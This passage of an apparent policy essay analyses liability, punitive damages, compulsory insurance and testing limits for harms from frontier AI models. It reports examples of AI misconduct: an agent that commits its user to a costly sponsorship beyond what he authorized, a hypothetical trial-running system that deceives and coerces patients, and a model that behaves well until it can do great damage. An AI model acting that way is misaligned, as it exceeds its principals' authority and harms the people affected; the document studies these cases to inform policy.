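But a negligence claim is harder to prove. The victim has to show that both the model and the developer's carelessness caused the harm. The monitoring cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, so it would have prevented about half of the attacks. The victim has to show that it would more likely than not have prevented this particular attack, and a 50% chance falls just short of that standard. If courts applied the requirement rigidly and no better evidence turned up, a careless developer would never pay damages.

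Weil makes a similar argument about testing. Someone injured by a model's bad advice may be able to prove that the developer tested too little, but would also have to prove that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of reasonable claims. If a company failed to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 case about a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Under this rule, the victims in the example would have their case heard by a jury. It is hard to predict whether courts will be as generous in AI cases.

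The difficulty of proving a claim can also give developers bad incentives. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of who used it and for what. It has no such records if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. Ramakrishnan points out that publishing the weights may be more dangerous but lead to fewer successful lawsuits. Negligence discourages this choice in a way that strict liability does not, because a jury could find the decision to publish careless.

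The threat of lawsuits may also discourage developers from researching their models' dangers, because any problem they find becomes evidence for future plaintiffs. In 2024 van der Merwe and two colleagues suggested strict liability as a possible remedy, since a developer would then owe damages whether or not it knew of the danger. Two years later Ramakrishnan, one of those colleagues, had come to think that this could make matters worse. Under strict liability, evidence that a model caused harm is enough to make the developer owe damages, so the developer has even more reason to avoid finding it. Both effects seem real, and nobody has measured which is larger for AI companies. Either way, this weakens one of the main arguments for liability, that developers will use what they know about their own models.

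### When several parties contributed

Most uses of AI involve more than one party. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay it, and after the organizers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorized the agent to approach people but not to spend that much, and the developer could hardly have foreseen the deal. Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorized, and assign responsibility accordingly.

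How courts divide responsibility affects who takes precautions. Suppose that in the cyberattack example courts always split damages equally among the developer, the company that built an application on the model, and the deployer. Under strict liability, installing the monitoring would then save the developer only a third of the $5 million, or about $1.7 million, so the developer would leave it out. The other two companies would each save the same amount but may be unable to install it. An equal split would therefore discourage a worthwhile precaution, unless the three companies can agree in advance to share the cost.

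Holding the developer liable for everything is the opposite mistake. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. If the original developer were strictly liable, it would have a good reason to refuse such partnerships. A negligence rule places the loss on the careless party, provided a court can identify that party.

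Some proposals use joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any liable party, and that party must then recover the others' shares itself. This protects victims when a wrongdoer has disappeared or gone bankrupt. In practice, much of the pressure would fall on the developer, which is usually the richest party and the easiest to find.

### Benefits that the developer cannot charge for

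Suppose the deployment in this example also brings $4 million a year in benefits beyond the developer's profit, to people who pay nothing, such as hospitals that learn about security holes from free reports. With monitoring, society gains $2 million a year, which is the $3 million profit plus the $4 million in other benefits, minus $5 million of expected harm. Negligence lets the deployment go ahead, but strict liability still stops it because the developer would still lose $2 million a year.

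Weil proposes paying for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. With a subsidy of $4 million, the strictly liable developer would make $2 million and go ahead. He argues that excusing developers from damages is a poorly targeted subsidy. This seems right, since the size of that subsidy depends on how much harm a company does rather than how much good.

Ramakrishnan thinks subsidies cannot solve the problem, because developers also make many small decisions about what a model will do. Suppose users ask which doses of a common medicine are safe. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse too often. A general grant doesn't change this, because the developer gets the money whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would work, and a legislature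 is unlikely to design one.

This is a strong objection to strict liability for everything a general-purpose model does. It is weaker for abilities with few innocent uses, such as designing new pathogens, because too much caution there does little damage. Monitoring that costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of harm is also worth installing, however useful the model is, as long as the monitoring doesn't impair the model's useful features.

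### Shavell's criteria for choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four considerations that determine whether society should control a risk through liability or regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

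Liability works better than regulation when private parties know more than officials do, as AI developers do about their own models. This advantage shrinks for the most serious dangers, where developers are guessing too. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that the companies most eager to deploy may be the ones that most underestimate the risk. A strictly liable developer that believed the annual chance of an attack was 0.5%, when it was really 1%, would expect to pay $2.5 million and would go ahead for a profit of $3 million.

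Regulation works better than liability when those who cause harm could not pay for all of it or might never be sued. Both are serious possibilities for AI. A large developer could probably pay for $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, but not for the harm from a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts have to act only after an accident, while a regulator has to supervise every company, including the many that would never have caused one. This matters less for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers to supervise.

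Shavell found that existing law largely follows this pattern. Liability governs typical torts, and regulators closely control activities with major hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed formally that neither tool reduces risk to the right level on its own, because regulators lack information and injurers discount their liability when they might not be sued or be able to pay. Using both is generally better. Applied to AI, his criteria favour liability for fraud, bad advice and moderate cyberattacks, and regulation for disasters.

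### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Shavell. They think tort law can fill the gap while the United States has little regulation of frontier AI, and can support regulation once it exists. If forced to choose, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied three months later that liability should be the main tool, with regulation and other policies filling its gaps.

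His main reason is that liability deals directly with the externality. He compares AI with climate change, where governments can measure a factory's carbon emissions but can't trace a particular flood to them, so a tax on emissions works better than lawsuits. He expects the reverse with AI: nobody can measure how much risk a new model adds, but victims will often be able to trace a harm to a particular system. Tracing is plausible when an AI agent defrauds a customer, but much less so when a bank login is stolen.

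Some catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for, and van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes refuse to impose enormous liability. Weil agrees that existing law fails in these cases. He proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

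They also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage useful work. Weil responds that regulation would discourage at least as much of it for the same reduction in risk, because officials have to guess at both the danger and the cost of compliance, and will make some rules too strict and others too lax. He adds that a jury makes its estimate after a system has failed, when more is known. That is true, but liability influences developers through what they expect before release, when they have to guess what a future jury will conclude without the information the jury will have.

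Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that lawsuits can take years or decades, and that most settle before a judge can set a precedent. Weil proposes that legislatures write the liability rules in advance, since developers respond to the expectation of liability rather than to the judgments. This is a good answer, but it gives up one of tort law's attractions, that it needs no new statute.

For developers that underestimate their own risks, Weil would require liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A company could not deploy a model unless it found affordable cover or raised enough capital to insure itself. He admits that this is partly regulation. An insurer that refused to cover a model would have much the same power as an official who refused to license it.

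Weil concedes that liability has several other limits. No one could sue over some harms. For instance, if Meta published a model that Chinese companies learned from, and their progress led OpenAI to hurry and release something dangerous, no court would make Meta pay for the harm. Liability also works poorly against foreign developers, and companies may be unable to defend their models against hackers working for a foreign state.

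Both sides want legislatures to clarify the liability rules, and both accept regulation for some dangers, so they are closer than they first appear. Ramakrishnan's emphasis has changed with the technology. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that prescriptive regulation might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous abilities were emerging and called for independent experts or officials with the power to check developers' safety work before harm occurs.

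Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether small accidents will come before large ones. Weil acknowledges that developers may take too much risk if they are confident that small accidents are unlikely to come first, because the lawsuits he relies on would then be rare. He sees no strong reason to expect this. But a model that behaved well until it could do great damage would cause no small accidents first, and such a model is one of the main dangers that liability is supposed to prevent.

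### Putting a risk limit into a liability rule

A legislature can combine a risk limit with liability by writing the limit into the liability rule. For example, the limit could be that no deployment may pose more than a 1% annual chance of a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage.

The limit could serve as the standard of care. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A developer that deployed without monitoring, at a 2% risk, would then be negligent, and the court would not have to apply the Hand formula. A developer exactly at the 1% limit would have a good but incomplete defence. Courts normally treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient, so a victim could still argue that another cheap precaution was reasonable.

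A safe harbour would rule out that argument and protect any developer that met the limit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar protection based on certification instead of a number. Private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, would certify developers that volunteered and so protect them from tort liability when customers misuse their models, which would give developers a strong reason to join. Van der Merwe and colleagues caution that such shields also reduce the incentive to do better than the standard. In the example, a developer at 1% would have no reason to spend $1 million on halving the risk again. If the developer had estimated 1% but the true risk was 3%, the victims would bear the resulting losses.

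The limit could also be the trigger for strict liability. A developer below it would pay only for harm caused by negligence, while one above it would pay for all the harm its system caused, however careful it had been. No official would have to ban anything, and a developer could still deploy a very valuable model above the limit if it was willing to cover the damage. The drawback is that expected liability would jump at the limit. With a limit of 0.5%, a careful developer just below it would expect to pay nothing, and one just above it would expect to pay $2.5 million a year. That would add to the temptation to understate risk, so independent checks would matter even more.

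Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, combines several of these ideas in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He proposes strict, joint and several liability for systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow or passive, or by giving sufficient guarantees that it was safe and controllable. Separately, regulators would require the developers of more powerful systems to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level. He would also cap the computing power any developer may use.

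Suppose the system in the example is an autonomous, general-purpose agent. Under Aguirre's scheme, its developer would be strictly liable and would expect to lose $2 million a year. If the developer sold a narrow tool that only checked a customer's own network, it would owe nothing as long as it took reasonable care. The scheme therefore rewards companies for building limited tools rather than autonomous agents, as Aguirre intends. A developer that qualifies for his safe harbour can still be sued for negligence.

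The scheme depends on knowing which systems belong in the strict category. Ramakrishnan raises this problem for any rule that applies strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in complicated software, which is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in simple software. These are differences of degree, and a court drawing a line between them would end up weighing risks and benefits much as it does in a negligence case. Autonomy and generality also increase gradually, so Aguirre's categories would need similar judgements.

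The exemption for safe systems has a different weakness. No developer can yet guarantee that a highly capable autonomous system is safe and controllable, so for these systems strict liability would be unconditional in practice. That suits Aguirre, who doesn't want companies to build them for now. A legislature that wanted them built carefully would need an exemption that a careful developer could qualify for. A numerical risk limit could provide one, if independent evaluators could estimate a system's risk well enough to tell whether it met the limit.

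## Harms too large for a developer to pay: punitive damages and insurance

A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has less reason to be cautious if the damages it could owe exceed its assets. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, and a safeguard costing $40 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would cut expected harm from $100 million to $50 million a year, so its benefit to society would exceed its cost. A developer that could pay any judgment would save the same $50 million in expected damages and would install the safeguard. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose only $20 billion. The safeguard would cut its expected payments by only $10 million a year, from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer would leave it out. The developer would need at least $80 billion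 in assets for the safeguard to save it as much as it cost.

The gap between the safeguard's value to society and its value to the developer grows with the size of the disaster. If the loss were $1 trillion, the safeguard would be worth $500 million a year to society and still only $10 million to the developer. If nobody were left to sue, the developer would pay nothing, however rich it was. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He counts extinction as "practically non-compensable", along with any disaster that stops the legal system from working or leads to damages nobody could collect.

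Economists have found one effect of bankruptcy that instead encourages spending on safety. Money a company spends on safety would otherwise go to its victims in a bankruptcy, so safety is slightly cheaper for a company that expects to go bankrupt. The effect is very small for rare disasters. In the example, it is worth 0.05% of $40 million, or $20,000 a year.

The leading developers differ a lot in their exposure to this problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether each could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, which he takes as the most insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Most of the startups probably could not, though he thought Anthropic and OpenAI might raise the money from investors. To his own surprise, he concluded that judgment-proofness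 distorts developers' decisions less than the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that safety research costs one company money but benefits all its rivals. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

That seems right for a $20 billion loss, but it may not hold for much larger ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone. Liability for an engineered epidemic on that scale would bankrupt Alphabet as well as a startup.

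### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been far worse. Punitive damages go beyond compensation, and courts normally award them to punish or deter.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into taking part, and they fall ill and sue. The case shows that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, and its developer could not have been sure that the deception would be so limited. If releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would add punitive damages equal to a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy, divided among the victims of related accidents.

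He gives the formula in a post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that no court could make it pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the injuries also halves that risk, and 0.2 if halving them cuts the risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms.

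In the running example, the developer can pay $20 billion of the $100 billion loss, so $80 billion is uncollectable and N is 0.1% of that, or $80 million. Suppose the same flaw also creates a 4% chance each year of one incident in which the model breaks into companies' networks and causes $50 million of damage, so CT is $2 million. If this is the only kind of small accident, EP and EA are equal and cancel out. A company that lost $5 million would receive 80 × 5 / 2, or $200 million, in punitive damages, and all the victims together would receive $2 billion. A 4% chance of paying $2 billion costs the developer an average of $80 million a year, which equals N.

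The safeguard halves both risks. The table shows the developer's expected yearly payments in millions of dollars.

| | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the large loss | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Compensation for the small incident | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Punitive damages | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 102 | 51 | 51 |

The safeguard now saves $51 million and costs $40 million, so the developer installs it.

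When there are several kinds of accident, the elasticities affect how the damages are divided among victims. Suppose the model also makes billing errors that cost customers another $2 million a year in expectation, and that the elasticity is 0.2 for these errors and 1 for the break-ins. Break-in victims would then get about $67 million of the expected $80 million, and billing-error victims about $13 million. The developer therefore has the strongest reason to prevent the accidents that most resemble the catastrophe.

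CT is harder for a court to measure than the post suggests. The post suggests that the jury need only estimate the harm a model has actually done, since the developer will withdraw a model that has misbehaved. But in the example the actual harm is $50 million and the expected harm was $2 million. A jury that used the actual figure would award $80 million in total instead of $2 billion, and a 4% chance of paying $80 million is an expected cost of only $3.2 million a year. Unless such accidents were nearly certain, the scheme works as intended only if the jury also estimates how likely the small accident was.

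### Objections to the punitive damages

N is harder to estimate. Weil would have experts test the model for particular routes to catastrophe, estimating both the chance that it is capable of each route and the chance that it would take that route if capable. Adding up the risks from these routes gives a lower bound, because there may be routes nobody tested. The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have at the time of release, without relying too much on hindsight. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that juries already put numbers on pain and suffering, and that their errors do little damage if they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

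This answer works well for moderate risks but poorly for the ones he cares most about. At $10 million per life, which the interviewer says US regulators use (courts tend to use somewhat less), eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction makes N $80 billion. The example developer has $20 billion, so it is judgment-proof against the punitive damages as well. Even at 1 in 100 million, the level Stuart Russell would accept for a whole year, N is $800 million. If small incidents are as rare as in the example, a single one would bring an award of $20 billion, which is everything the developer owns. Jury errors also stop cancelling out at this scale, because the developer cannot pay the excess when a jury guesses too high but still pays too little when a jury guesses too low.

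Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For instance, a developer could train its model not to break into networks in the situations that usually lead to lawsuits, without fixing the underlying flaw. Weil accepts that this is a real danger and replies, in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that the formula must put heavy weight on elasticity.

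The arithmetic partly supports him. If the developer halves the chance of a break-in to 2% and leaves the large risk unchanged, CT falls to $1 million and the total award doubles to $4 billion. The expected punitive bill stays at $80 million, so preventing half the accidents saves the developer almost nothing. But preventing all of them reduces the bill to zero. Elasticity doesn't help in that case, because it only determines which victims receive the money, and there are none. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that the scheme fails without these smaller accidents, which serve as warning shots.

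American law is a further obstacle. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil's scheme needs them to be available against a developer who was neither malicious nor reckless. A legislature could change that rule, but not the constitutional limits on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards would satisfy due process if their ratio to compensatory damages were well above single digits. The ratio in the example is 40 to 1. With a cap of 9 to 1, the victims would receive $450 million in punitive damages, and the safeguard would save the developer a total of $20 million a year, half of what it costs.

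In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. N consists almost entirely of harm to people outside the case, and that harm never happened. To uphold such an award, a court would have to accept that it puts a price on a risk instead of punishing an injury. Weil acknowledges in the interview that due process limits the ratio and that judges would enforce the limit. This constraint may be the most serious practical objection to his scheme in the United States, because better risk estimates would not remove it.

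The awards would also be a windfall. A company that lost $5 million in a break-in and received $200 million might not try very hard to prevent the next one. Weil considers diverting part of the money into an AI safety fund, which would reduce this problem without lowering what the developer pays.

### Compulsory insurance and what it could change

Insurance also makes a developer bear some of the cost of a possible disaster in advance, through annual premiums. A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because the policy would mostly protect its victims. The state therefore has to require it.

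Suppose the law makes the example developer buy $20 billion of cover that starts once its own assets are gone. The insurer's expected loss is $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it. If the premium tracks that loss, the safeguard lowers it by $10 million. This discount and the $10 million the developer saves on its own account together cover half the safeguard's cost. The developer would need $60 billion of cover for the safeguard to be worthwhile, three times the most that Trout thinks any company could buy. Weil puts the current ceiling lower, at around $10 billion for a policy.

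Insurers usually charge more than the expected loss, though, and much more for an unfamiliar danger. An insurer that charged four times the expected loss would cut the premium from $80 million to $40 million if the developer installed the safeguard, so the developer would install it. The insurer would have to be able to verify that the safeguard is in place and believe that it works.

Besides charging a premium, an insurer can influence a developer by inspecting the company, making the policy conditional on particular precautions, leaving the first part of any loss with the developer, or refusing a claim when the developer has broken the terms. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge based on what the inspectors find. An AI insurer might refuse to cover a model until outside testers had tried to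 make it break into a network.

Exclusions can remove these benefits of insurance. If the policy excludes attacks on power grids, the insurer has no reason to check whether the model can carry one out, and a developer that could not pay the damages passes the risk to the public without paying for it. A legislature that requires insurance therefore has to specify which harms the policy must cover.

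Insurance can also increase risk, because a developer with cover has less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout analyses when an insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the study.) His first condition is that something must already be distorting the developer's decisions, since an insurer can't improve on a developer that takes the right amount of care. This suggests that insurance is most likely to help with rare disasters and, as with strict liability, with harm to strangers.

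Trout's evidence on pollution fits this fairly well. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it seems to have had little benefit for small, frequent pollution, and in some cases it made companies less careful. Insurers give far more attention to a single large policy than to thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of that attention.

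Most of the success stories involve insurers that specialize in one industry or mutuals, which are owned by the companies they cover. A mutual keeps the benefit of its own safety research, because its members cannot easily take the results to a cheaper competitor. Ordinary insurers in a crowded market lose much of that benefit and may underprice the risk to win customers.

Trout finds several ways for insurance to fail:

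- Insurers can reduce claims without reducing accidents. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who bury damaging findings after a breach. Clear and strict liability leaves less room for this.
- Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer low safety standards, since a higher standard would make more of its customers liable.
- Harm that appears decades later, as with asbestos, comes too late to affect the premium.
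- Insurers have little influence over criminals, so they can do less about deliberate misuse of a model than about accidents.

Insurers have a mixed record of pricing rare disasters. A 1981 study calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one every 20,000. A later review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer. This is encouraging, although insurers may have assumed a higher risk partly to allow for uncertainty, not because they knew more. But before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport, relative to the amount insured, rose more than 275-fold. Trout's explanation is that insurers cope with dangers they have thought of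 but fail badly with others, and AI surely poses both kinds.

He then compares two laws. The first is a broad mandate, which might require every company that builds or uses AI to hold $100 million of insurance for all sorts of harm. He expects it to achieve little because insurers would compete for the small risks and exclude the catastrophic ones, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives. These are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so they have no reason to disagree with it about what is safe.

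The law he favours would apply only to the few most advanced developers. It would require them to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes and ban them from using captive insurers. He expects that ordinary insurers would not sell policies that large, so the developers would have to form a mutual, or the government would force insurers to set up a joint pool.

This design is more promising, but the mutual's obvious weakness is that developers, who Trout believes underestimate the danger, would own the company that prices it. He would require a high financial strength rating to keep premiums from being set too low, and each member would also have a reason to watch its competitors, whose accidents it would help pay for. It is hard to say whether this would be enough, because most of the people able to judge the risk work for the members. The joint pool would cost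 more and might do less research, but it would be more independent.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could sharply increase the cost of insuring against injury and so hurt the people it is meant to protect. This concern is strongest for everyday accidents, where victims may already have health or property insurance, and weaker for catastrophes caused by AI, which hardly anyone is insured against.

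### The nuclear model of shared and capped liability

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has extended to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). The Act channels liability to the plant's operator. The Act's cover pays the public even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out which company to sue.

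Each nuclear plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the operators of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, paid in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A 5% surcharge can raise the total to $165.9 million per reactor. For 95 reactors, this comes to about $15.8 billion, or $16.3 billion with the private insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* also gives a total of more than $16 billion.

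The operators owe nothing above that. The government, often described as the final layer, makes only a vague promise. Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act names no source for the money.

No accident covered by the Price-Anderson Act has yet exceeded the private insurance. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million then available, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. They immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The Act has therefore worked well for a moderate accident, but no large accident has tested it.

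The cap seems to give operators only a weak incentive to be careful. If one reactor caused $100 billion of damage, the pool would cover about 16% of it, and the operator responsible would owe the public at most about $166 million beyond its insurance. The law would have deliberately made that operator judgment-proof. But operators have other reasons to be careful. Federal inspectors can shut a plant down, and a meltdown destroys the operator's own reactor. An accident anywhere also costs every other operator money, so each has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

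Those reasons only partly apply to AI. A model that helps someone start an epidemic does not damage the developer's data centres, and the developer might be selling it again within weeks. There are also far fewer companies to share the cost. If five developers had to supply the $15.8 billion now spread across 95 reactors, each would owe about $3.2 billion. The larger ones could easily pay that, and being liable for it would give them a strong interest in how their rivals behave.

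A proposal for "shared residual liability", published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), keeps the sharing of liability among developers but does not need the cap. If one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of the harm, the others pay the rest. In the running example, five developers with $20 billion each could just cover the $100 billion. The developer at fault would still lose only its own $20 billion, so the rule would not directly increase its incentive to install the safeguard. Its rivals would together have $80 billion at stake. If it installed the safeguard, they would save an expected $40 million a year, which is exactly what the safeguard costs. They could press it to do so or help pay, if competition law and commercial secrecy allowed them to find out what it was doing.

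Trout and colleagues suggest combining an industry mutual with a government guarantee for the largest losses. As they point out, Price-Anderson has so far earned the US government a modest profit, but any guarantee against a rare disaster looks profitable until the disaster happens.

The government could instead charge for its guarantee. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay a compulsory fee based on the risk each one creates, including the risk of extinction. Officials would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own, and scoring their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. For the example developer, a fee equal to the expected harm it couldn't pay for would be $80 million a year without the safeguard and $40 million with it.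 This fee would create the same incentive as Weil's formula, with no need to wait for a small accident or persuade a court.

This is in effect a tax on risk. It can't compensate anyone for extinction, so its only value there is in changing what developers do beforehand. It depends on the experts' estimates even more directly than Weil's scheme does, and those estimates may still be wrong even if a scoring method encourages the experts to be honest.

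### What insurers are selling in 2026

Insurers are mostly moving away from AI risk. Until recently, their policies didn't mention it. Trout and colleagues, a group that includes staff of insurers, brokers and AI developers, report that as of March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such "silent" cover. For example, if a company's AI agent leaks customer records, an ordinary cyber policy may have to pay, even though the insurer didn't consider the agent when it set the premium.

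The Insurance Services Office drafts standard policy forms for American insurers. Its new wording, which took effect in January 2026, lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and property damage. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. The standard definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, so it applies to both a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that moves money.

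A few insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Some add it to an existing cyber policy, often with a low limit. Others sell separate policies that cover up to $50 million in losses from invented answers, leaked data or copyright claims. That is one two-thousandth of the $100 billion loss in the example. Demand seems high, since over 90% of business leaders in one survey said they needed insurance tailored to generative AI. But many underwriters may misjudge the risks they are covering. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in a separate survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

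Insurers particularly fear a single fault that hits thousands of customers at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, so a defect in one model could produce claims from across the economy on the same day. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses that start with a failure of the underlying model. This exclusion is prudent for insurers, but it means that the new policies would do little to discipline the companies that train those models.

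The largest developers may not need to buy insurance from outside companies for smaller claims. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, and Trout expects the biggest companies to use them to meet any insurance requirement that allows it. Outsiders can learn very little about the danger of Alphabet's models from a premium that one part of the company pays to another.

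The available prices are rough. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the maximum payout each year, and liability cover for technology companies between 0.3% and 3%. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover for 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year, or $18 million to $30 million on a $300 million policy. Most of that price is probably a charge for uncertainty about the risk, since expected losses alone would justify it only if insurers expected to pay out in full every 10 to 17 years. The estimate is informal, and no law yet requires anyone to buy such a policy.

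No insurer sells cover for the largest disasters. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. Regulators therefore have no market price for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a named disaster occurs, could in principle provide one, but investors would first need someone to assess the models, because developers know far more about them than any buyer does.

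## What testing and proof can show about rare failures

A risk limit is useful only if a developer can show that its model stays below the limit. The obvious way is to run the model many times and count the failures. The failures that matter most are rare, so the count will usually be zero, and the developer then has to work out how much zero failures proves about the true failure rate.

### The rule of three

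Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual standard, a tester with a clean record can reject any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

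| Claim about the failure rate | Clean running needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 per attempt | 300 attempts |
| Below 1 in a million per attempt | 3 million attempts |
| Below 1 in 100,000 per year | 300,000 years |
| Below 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

One failure along the way raises the requirement for "below 1 in a million" from 3 million attempts to about 4.7 million.

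Testers can shorten a test by running many copies of a system at once, but this doesn't help them check a yearly limit on catastrophes, because they have only one world to observe.

By the same arithmetic, ten failed attempts at a hacking task are weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The rule of three gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small samples. A criminal with a 26% chance per attempt would need about four attempts on average to succeed.

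### The limits that software engineers found

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. They calculated that engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for the first failure.

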